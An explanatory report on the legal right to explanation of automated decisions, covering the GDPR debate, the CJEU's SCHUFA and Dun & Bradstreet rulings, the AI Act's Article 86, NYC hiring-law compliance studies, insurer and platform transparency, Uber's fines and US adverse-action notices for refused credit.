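The third argument has the most evidence. French and British law required companies to name the factors they considered but not the exact weight of each. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a credit agency, could keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret. Germany had also passed a separate right to the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision, which would have been unnecessary if the right of access already covered them. Austria was less consistent. In one decision, its data protection commission held that the right of access covered the criteria and their weights, although trade secrets could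 limit disclosure.

Even if a court found a right to explanation, Wachter and colleagues expected it to apply to few decisions. The word "solely" in Article 22 might let a company avoid the article by having an employee approve each result without really considering it. The Parliament had proposed "solely or predominantly", but the final text kept only "solely". Article 22 could also be read as either a prohibition or a right to object. If it was only a right to object, a bank could automate any decision until somebody objected.

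### What they wanted changed

Wachter and colleagues first recommend writing a right to explanation into Article 22, or having individual countries legislate for one, although their paper's title sounds like opposition to such a right. They reason that a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it. They also warn lawmakers to consider the harm to innovation from requiring every automated method to be understandable to humans.

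Five more recommendations are for lawmakers to clarify what Article 15 requires, when a decision is solely automated, which effects are significant, and when automation is "necessary" for a contract, and to state that Article 22 is a prohibition. The final two recommendations, which go beyond the text, are for audits, perhaps by a trusted third party who could examine a model without exposing its owner's secrets, and for more research into which explanations are feasible and what could be used instead.

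They also predicted how a right to explanation might emerge without new legislation. National courts or the CJEU could infer it from the right to contest a decision in Article 22, or find it in the right of access in Article 15. They rated these as the most likely routes, although elsewhere in the paper they called the Article 15 route "plausible (but unlikely)".

### "Meaningful information"

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, a reply published later in 2017, Selbst and Powles object that Wachter and colleagues defined the right narrowly and then denied that it existed. They argue that a right to have a system explained is also a right to explanation. They fear that the first company sued under the GDPR would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper in its defence.

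Selbst and Powles base their reading on the word "meaningful", which the GDPR's lawmakers added to the 1995 directive's requirement of "knowledge of the logic involved". They argue that the information must mean something to the affected person, who presumably has no technical training. They would test it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to use her other rights, for instance by judging whether she has a claim for discrimination. They would leave the method of explanation open, because a fixed formula could rule out useful systems that a company could explain in some other way.

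They also dispute both distinctions. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so an applicant who knows a bank's complete scoring rules and her own data can work out her result even before the bank announces it. On this view, explaining the system also explains the decision, and the timing hardly matters.

That is convincing for a scorecard. But nobody can give an applicant the complete rules of a complicated model in a form she could follow, so a general explanation has to leave things out. Suppose the bank truthfully tells everyone that debts usually matter more than missed payments. The applicant in the earlier example could not learn from this that she was at 55% mostly because high debts and a missed payment together lowered her score far more than either would have alone.

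Selbst and Powles acknowledge that a summary of what usually matters may explain much to a typical person and nothing to an unusual one. They reply that such a summary would then not be meaningful to the unusual person. Their argument therefore depends on the purpose of the information. The predictability of models adds little support, and even less for language models, which often generate words partly at random.

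Malgieri and Comandé also defend a broad reading. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, they point out that an algorithm can be unintelligible even to the company that uses it, so publishing it would be transparent without helping anyone. They propose "legibility", which requires a system to be both transparent and understandable, and apply it to how an algorithm is built and how the company uses it. Companies would test their own systems for legibility. Where explanations conflict with trade secrets, Malgieri and Comandé think the law generally favours the person's data rights.

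### Whether explanation is the right remedy

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, worry more about what people would gain from the right than about whether it exists. They fear a "transparency fallacy", which their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes as an illusion of remedy. A person who receives an explanation may have no practical way to change the decision. The later paper also argues that meaningful information about algorithms is easier to produce than many people think, so their doubt is not mainly technical.

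They would put more effort into other parts of the GDPR. People can ask companies to erase their data or transfer it elsewhere. Companies must build data protection into their systems from the start and, for risky uses, assess the likely harm in advance. Outside bodies can certify that a company meets a standard. Several of these tools could improve a system for everyone, including people who never find out that it made a decision about them.

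This is a strong objection to relying on explanation alone, but explanation can work alongside other tools, such as impact assessments. A company that must be ready to explain any decision has a reason to document its model properly. An applicant also can't learn from an impact assessment that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The first of the two main judgments dealt with a gap that Wachter and colleagues had described. A bank refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrets and would not reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and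 that its customers made the decisions.

If that was right, nobody had to explain the score, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the bank, which had made it, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing and its effects are significant. The difficult question was whether a score could be a "decision" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU (2023) ruled that it can, because the term is broad and, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Calculating a probability of repayment is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned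 that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The judgment also settled the ambiguity in Article 22, which was still controversial when *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reviewed the arguments. The CJEU held that the article is a prohibition, so a company breaks it by making such a decision without a valid exception, whether or not anyone objects. SCHUFA could rely only on a German law about scoring, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

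The court did not specify how much weight a score must carry for a decision to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score is clearly covered, but one that gives the score a third of the weight in its own assessment may not be.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

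The credit-scoring company gave the applicant a score and stated that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. But according to this information, her credit standing was very good, which could not explain why she had been refused a cheap phone contract.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK went to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what compliance would involve. The expert's minimum was:

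- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU started with the word "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had. Some translations of Article 15 emphasise that the information is useful and others that it is important or relevant, and the court concluded that these meanings complement each other. It then considered the purpose of the information. People can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for that decision. Article 15 therefore provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how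 the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and the company must give one even if the model is complex. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", the agency had to explain to CK any difference between the assessment she was shown and the one sent to the phone company.

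Disclosing the algorithm or describing every step in detail does not satisfy this duty, because a person could not readily understand either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, in 2017.

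The CJEU ruled that an agency that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

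The court did not adopt the expert's list or state whether a company must ever disclose the weights, leaving those details to the Vienna court. By then, more than five years had passed since the first ruling in CK's favour, and the dispute had involved a data protection authority, a city council and three courts. The case illustrates Edwards and Veale's point that a right may do little to help the person who uses it. But the judgment now binds every credit agency in the EU, so other applicants should not have to fight the same case.

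### How much of the 2017 argument survives

Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation. This caution seems unnecessary about whether the right exists, given the court's own words, though it is more reasonable about how detailed an explanation must be.

| Argument in 2017 | Position after the two judgments |
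|---|---|
| No binding right to an explanation of a specific decision | The CJEU found one in Article 15 |
| Recital 71 cannot create a right by itself | Still true, though the CJEU used the recital to interpret Article 15 |
| Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards | Still true, but people can now use Article 15 to support those safeguards |
| A score that only prepares someone else's decision may escape the rules | The rules apply if the lender draws strongly on the score |
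| Article 22 might be only a right to object | It is a prohibition |
| Trade secrets will limit explanations | Still true, but an authority or court decides by how much |

Wachter and colleagues were therefore wrong about the central point, though the CJEU reached its result by a route they had identified. Two of their recommendations, the prohibition and independent scrutiny of trade secrets, are now partly law. Their claim about notices under Articles 13 and 14 still makes sense, because a company generally can't give reasons for a decision before making it.

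The largest remaining problem is the word "solely", which may limit the right to decisions made without human involvement. In the running example, an applicant at 55%, whom the bank refuses automatically, can demand an explanation under Article 15. An applicant at 70%, whom an underwriter refuses after reading her file, may not be able to, because a person made the decision. When the model abstains, an applicant can therefore lose her right to an explanation.

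A token review would not have this effect. Selbst and Powles quote draft guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment may also help if the underwriter nearly always follows the score. But the CJEU was partly concerned about information falling into a gap between two companies. A bank that produces its own scores has no such gap, so it is uncertain whether the court would treat an internal score the same way.

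### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would help the applicant at 70%. It covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if the decision is not solely automated. The affected person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The bank would have to tell her what part the score played and, in outline, why the underwriter refused her.

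The right has several limits:

- It applies only to uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits. It leaves out critical infrastructure, which is also in that annex. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is outside the right too, so a patient could not generally use it to question eye-screening software.
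- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant whom the bank refuses automatically would therefore rely on the GDPR.

The duty falls on the deployer, which recreates the difficulty from the SCHUFA case, because a bank that buys a score may not know how the agency produced it. The Act does require suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that help deployers interpret the output, but Article 86 itself does not let an applicant question the supplier. Enforcement also looks weaker than under the GDPR, where breaching people's rights can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act's main list of fines does not mention Article 86,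 so national law sets the penalty.

Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like the high-risk rules that lawmakers have since postponed. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 covered three sections of Chapter III, which contains those rules. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay in that form would not change its starting date.

An applicant might still get no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. The article that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved is in another postponed section, and few people will ask for an explanation of a system they don't know was used. The better reading is probably that Article 86 has no practical effect until the high-risk rules start, but a court might disagree.

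### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission also proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, in a bill separate from the changes to the AI Act. The bill would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions. A company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead.

This would resolve the uncertainty about "necessary" that Wachter and colleagues had complained of, but in favour of companies. As they had feared, the company itself would decide what was necessary. A bank could more easily justify automatic refusals, although applicants would keep the right to contest them.

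Another part of the proposal, which could matter more for explanations, would let companies refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try to use this to withhold an explanation from an applicant who wants it to help her get a loan. She would have a good argument against the refusal, since the CJEU held that the main purpose of this part of Article 15 is to help people contest automated decisions, but she might have to go to court to make it.

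### Whether an explanation reveals a wrong decision

An explanation that satisfies the CJEU can show a loan applicant that the bank used an old figure for her debts or considered a factor that the law forbids it to use. It usually can't show that the prediction was wrong, because if the bank refuses the loan, nobody can see whether she would have repaid it.

A company can also choose an explanation that hides what an applicant would most like to know. In Martens and colleagues' example, a bank did not tell an applicant about the effect of her sex. In CK's case, the data included her sex, age and address. The CJEU's suggestion concerns changes in "the personal data taken into account", which a court could interpret as including all three. But the CJEU did not explicitly rule out a selective answer.

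*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* described the limits of after-the-fact explanations, which give further grounds for doubt. An applicant could receive a clear letter that meets every formal requirement but misdescribes the model. The legal standard of "actually applied" forbids this, but she can't tell from the letter whether the company has complied.

The Vienna court asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the agency's account. The CJEU did not give her a general right to check it. She can check that her own data are correct, but information about other people, such as the list of scores the expert wanted, goes first to an authority or a court.

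This arrangement is a partial answer to the critics. Even if the letter proves little, disputing it can bring the formula and comparable cases before someone who can demand and test them. An expert could run CK's data through the formula to see whether it produced the score the phone company received. To find out whether the model underestimated women in general, the expert would need outcomes for many other people, which is closer to the audits Wachter and colleagues recommended. An authority can run such an audit without waiting for someone like CK to take a dispute over a €10 phone contract through years of litigation.

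## Whether affected persons receive notices and explanations

CK spent years in court over her phone contract, but she knew that a credit agency had scored her. Someone who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to ask how it worked. Researchers and regulators have looked for notices and explanations on employers' websites, in companies' replies to customers, in official databases and in individual cases. They can't say what share of automated decisions comes with an explanation, because nobody has a full list of the decisions.

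### Hiring notices in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must tell candidates that it uses such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

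Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents in October and November 2023 for *Null Compliance*. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed.

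| | Employers | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The law allows employers to send notices only to applicants. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see any notices sent that way. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold outside professional jobs.

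The documents that employers did publish were hard to find. Some employers put them in the website's footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

### Why a missing notice may be lawful

The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one has to tell candidates about it. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails said it did not.

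An employer with no visible notice might use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, send its notices by email or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those the law requires to. Thirteen notices among the 391 employers would mean 65% compliance if the law covered 20 of them, but 6.5% if it covered 200.

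The 18 employers that had published an audit are more informative, because most of them had presumably accepted that the law might apply. The students found a notice for only 11 of them, but at least three of the other seven had no New York jobs open at the time, so they had no advertisement to put a notice beside.

The published audits may also be more favorable than the unpublished ones. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told Lara Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit but declined to publish it. Such clients may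 fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

Public audit reports remained uncommon after the first few months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the reports they knew of by early November 2024, a total of 44.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, but candidates who get no notice are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was ineffective.

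DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's audit of how the law is enforced. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

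The Comptroller's comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were poor. It doesn't show how many employers failed to publish anything, because both reviews started from companies that had published something. The department has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could help with null compliance, since an inspector who sees how much weight an employer gives a score can judge whether the law applies.

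### What British employers told their regulator

For *Recruitment rewired*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. UK law, like the GDPR, requires extra safeguards for such decisions, and the ICO's evidence suggested that employers did not have all of them in place. The ICO told employers to inform candidates better.

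The employers took part voluntarily, and those with the most to hide probably declined, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The regulator's summary doesn't include the number of these employers that gave candidates an adequate notice. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had acted on the regulator's recommendations by the end of March 2026.

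### Asking insurers how they set prices

A person can also ask a company directly for an explanation. Between December 2018 and May 2021, customers of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden did so on behalf of researchers in those countries. Each customer cited the GDPR and asked for meaningful information about the logic behind the automated pricing of their policy. The researchers used one real customer per company so that the insurer would treat the letter as an ordinary request.

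Two insurers never replied, and several others took longer than the month the GDPR normally allows. Most of the rest named some of the facts that affected the price, most often the customer's address, but rarely gave the weight of each fact. None appeared to give a complete explanation. Two Danish companies did best, listing the customer's own details and the exact price reductions they had applied. Another explained that people in areas with few burglaries pay less, which is easy to understand but doesn't tell a customer how much her own address affected her price.

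Several insurers denied making an automated decision. A Finnish company wrote that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish insurer said its software had only a supporting role. Others gave some information but withheld the details as trade secrets.

These replies could be evasive or correct. The GDPR's duty clearly applies to decisions made solely by software that significantly affect someone, and the price of home insurance may not be significant enough. The researchers also found that the English text of the GDPR seems to limit the duty to such decisions, while the Polish and Finnish texts suggest a wider one. As with the New York notices, an outsider who gets a poor answer can't be sure that the company had to give a better one.

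A study with only one customer per company can't show whether an insurer treats its customers alike. In spring 2021, twelve people in Germany sent similar requests to 11 household insurers while researchers observed them. Two were customers of the same insurer and sent identical letters to the same address. The insurer told one of them only which factors affect the price. It gave the other a rough formula: a rate for the area and the insured risks, multiplied by the size of the home, minus any discounts.

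The other German replies varied just as much. One insurer sent an advertising consent form. Another did not reply, and when the customer phoned after two months, she learned that no employee read the mailbox the company had given for data protection requests. The most useful reply listed every factor with its weight, so the customer could see what she might change and could compare insurers.

None of the 12 had ever used this right, and the researchers gave them a letter that cited the correct articles. Most customers would have neither the letter nor an observer waiting for the reply, so they may well give up sooner.

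All of these requests came before the CJEU's 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet, which clarified what an explanation must contain, so they don't show how companies respond now. Courts have begun to require more. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

### Replies to other data requests

Requests for personal data are much more common than requests about automated decisions, and response rates depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which popular websites and businesses responded to between 55% and 93% of researchers' GDPR requests. When another team asked every registered data broker for the data it held on them, over 40% did not respond. Data brokers trade in information about people who are mostly not their customers, so they have less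 reason to keep those people happy.

A reply can also be incomplete. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 access requests connected to the Austrian privacy group's own cases since 2018. By its count, 16.5% received a satisfactory answer, 53.7% an incomplete one and almost 30% none. These figures almost certainly exaggerate how often companies fail, because noyb takes companies to regulators and courts, and requests that went badly are more likely to become its cases. The group was also arguing against the Commission's plan to let companies refuse more access requests.

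The failures still matter for automated decisions, because a company that can't produce a customer's data probably can't explain how its model used that data.

### Public registers of government algorithms

Governments can publish a list of the systems they use, so that people don't have to ask. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe what a tool is for, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

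Departments were slow to comply. The register held nine records in late November 2024 and 33 by January 2025, and has grown since. By comparison, 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 were already using AI, most of them for one or two purposes.

These numbers can't be turned into a compliance rate. The survey counted all uses of AI, including internal ones that the register doesn't cover, while the register includes simpler algorithms that the survey left out. Only an independent inventory of government systems would show how many records are missing.

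New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The city says the March 2026 edition documented a record number, but City & State (2026) reports that the list relies on agencies to declare their own tools. A longer list could mean that agencies are using more algorithms or that they are reporting more of the ones they already used.

Even a complete register would not notify people of decisions about them. A benefits claimant would have to know that the register exists, find the right tool and guess whether it had been used on her claim. The register's records are more useful to journalists, charities and lawyers, who can examine a tool on behalf of many people.

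### Reasons for moderation decisions

The largest public collection of reasons for decisions comes from online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must generally tell the user why, and say whether software detected the content or made the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy of this explanation, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

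Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design leaves platforms a lot of discretion over how much they reveal.

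The records come from forms in which platforms mostly choose from fixed categories. For example, a platform marks each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Researchers can therefore count far more decisions than they could by sending letters to companies. But the database doesn't contain the posts, so researchers can't check whether a reason fits the content. If a platform records "hate speech" for a post that quoted an insult in order to condemn it, the entry looks the same as a correct one.

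The database also holds the platform's copy of the reasons, but this does not prove that the user received them or found them clear. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken its duty to give reasons when it restricted the visibility of a Dutch user's account. People affected by such a restriction may notice only that fewer others are responding to them, so they especially depend on the platform's notice.

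### Uber's deactivated drivers

Regulators can demand internal records that customers and researchers never see. In 2020, the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about software that cut drivers off from the app. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

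According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's account of the case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data outside the EU. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber a further €824.99 million over automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's systems monitored people's driving and customer ratings, and temporarily deactivated accounts when they detected signs of fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. Low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found that these decisions involved no humans and significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. It therefore concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions.

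It also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers how it made these decisions. A driver whose account stops working knows the outcome, but to dispute it he needs to know that software judged his route to be a detour. He can then point out, for instance, that the direct road was closed.

Uber rejects much of this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Toby Sterling of Reuters reports the company's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

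That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the Dutch authority has not published its own count of affected drivers, so outsiders can't tell how small the problem was. The fine depended partly on Uber's worldwide turnover and equals about 1.85% of it.

Uber has appealed. The dispute over permanent deactivations is partly factual, because those decisions would fall outside the prohibition if Uber can show that employees properly reviewed them. Large GDPR fines are often overturned or reduced. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

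The drivers waited about six years for this decision, and the Dutch authority says that Uber has since stopped the practice. Their complaint succeeded with support from a human rights group and from PersonalData.io, a Swiss organisation that helped them request data about the decisions. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention when a system makes a decision about them.

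A case like this gives far more detail than a count of websites, but regulators pursue few companies, usually after a complaint. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence that a company informs people properly.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

In 1976, when many credit decisions were still made by hand, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require American lenders to give refused applicants reasons. The requirement was meant partly to expose discrimination and partly to help people learn how to qualify. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must include the specific main reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them within 60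 days.

This *adverse-action notice* avoids two of the gaps in European law. It is required whether a person or a model made the decision, so the applicant whom an underwriter refused at a score of 70% would get reasons, as would the one whom the software refused at 55%. The lender also has to contact the applicant first, so she doesn't need to know her rights beforehand.

The duty is narrower in other ways. The lender doesn't have to explain how its model works or mention that it used one. Official guidance on Regulation B says giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. But "you did not reach the required score" is not enough, because it only restates the refusal.

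If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If it used a credit score, it must give her the score and the main factors that lowered it.

### How a lender turns a score into reasons

A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can compare the applicant's points on each factor with those of other applicants. Under the guidance on Regulation B, the comparison group can be either applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 305 points and our applicant has 225.

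| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 60 | 95 | 35 | 120 | 60 |
| Missed payments | 70 | 110 | 40 | 115 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 50 | none | 85 | 30 |
| Time in job | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65 | 25 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, her main problem is missed payments, and her credit history is not a problem. Compared with all applicants, her main problem is her debts, and her credit history comes third. A letter based on either comparison would be acceptable, but the first is probably more useful to her because it shows where she falls short of people who got a loan.

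A neural network has no table of points, so lenders use methods such as SHAP, which also require them to choose a comparison group. Lenders must also translate the model's inputs into phrases that an applicant can understand.

Grouping related inputs can change which one a lender reports as the main reason for a decision. Suppose a model uses 12 measures of debt, each of which lowers an applicant's probability of repayment by 2 percentage points, while a missed payment lowers it by 10. The missed payment comes first if the lender ranks every input separately, but debt becomes the main reason if the lender adds the debt measures together, because they total 24 points. The grouped explanation is closer to what the applicant needs to know, but the software won't produce it unless someone at the lender has decided which inputs belong together.

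The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023, it added that lenders can't pick the closest phrase from the government's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

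### Whether the reasons are accurate and useful

Lenders send these notices routinely, but there is little public evidence on how often the reasons match what the model did. In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested seven companies' explanation tools and some freely available ones on credit models. Some tools reliably identified facts connected with a refusal, but quality varied and no tool was best on every test. The results show that lenders can give accurate reasons, but not how many do.

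CFPB examiners, who can inspect lenders' models, reported in January 2025 that some credit-card lenders used scoring models with more than 1,000 variables. They told lenders to test and validate their methods for choosing the reasons given in notices. This suggests that not all lenders were already doing so, though the report doesn't give the number of notices that were wrong.

Notices can be useful even when they explain little, because they lead people to their credit reports. In a study for the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, about 1,000 people checked their reports from the three main agencies with expert help. One in five had an error that an agency corrected after they disputed it. About 5% had errors that could have made them pay more for a loan or insurance. However, the participants were not people whom lenders had just refused, and someone who checks a report alone may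 miss errors that an expert would catch.

A notice does little to protect an applicant when a model has learned a bad rule from correct data, because the data contain no error for the applicant to dispute. The explanations that European law requires have the same limitation.

In 2026, US lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused credit, because an act of Congress requires it. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025 and proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, but the proposal did not change this duty. The agency also said in April 2025 that it would halve its number of examinations. Refused applicants can sue a lender that gives vague reasons or none, but they can rarely tell from the letter that a reason is false, so fewer examinations make false reasons harder to find.
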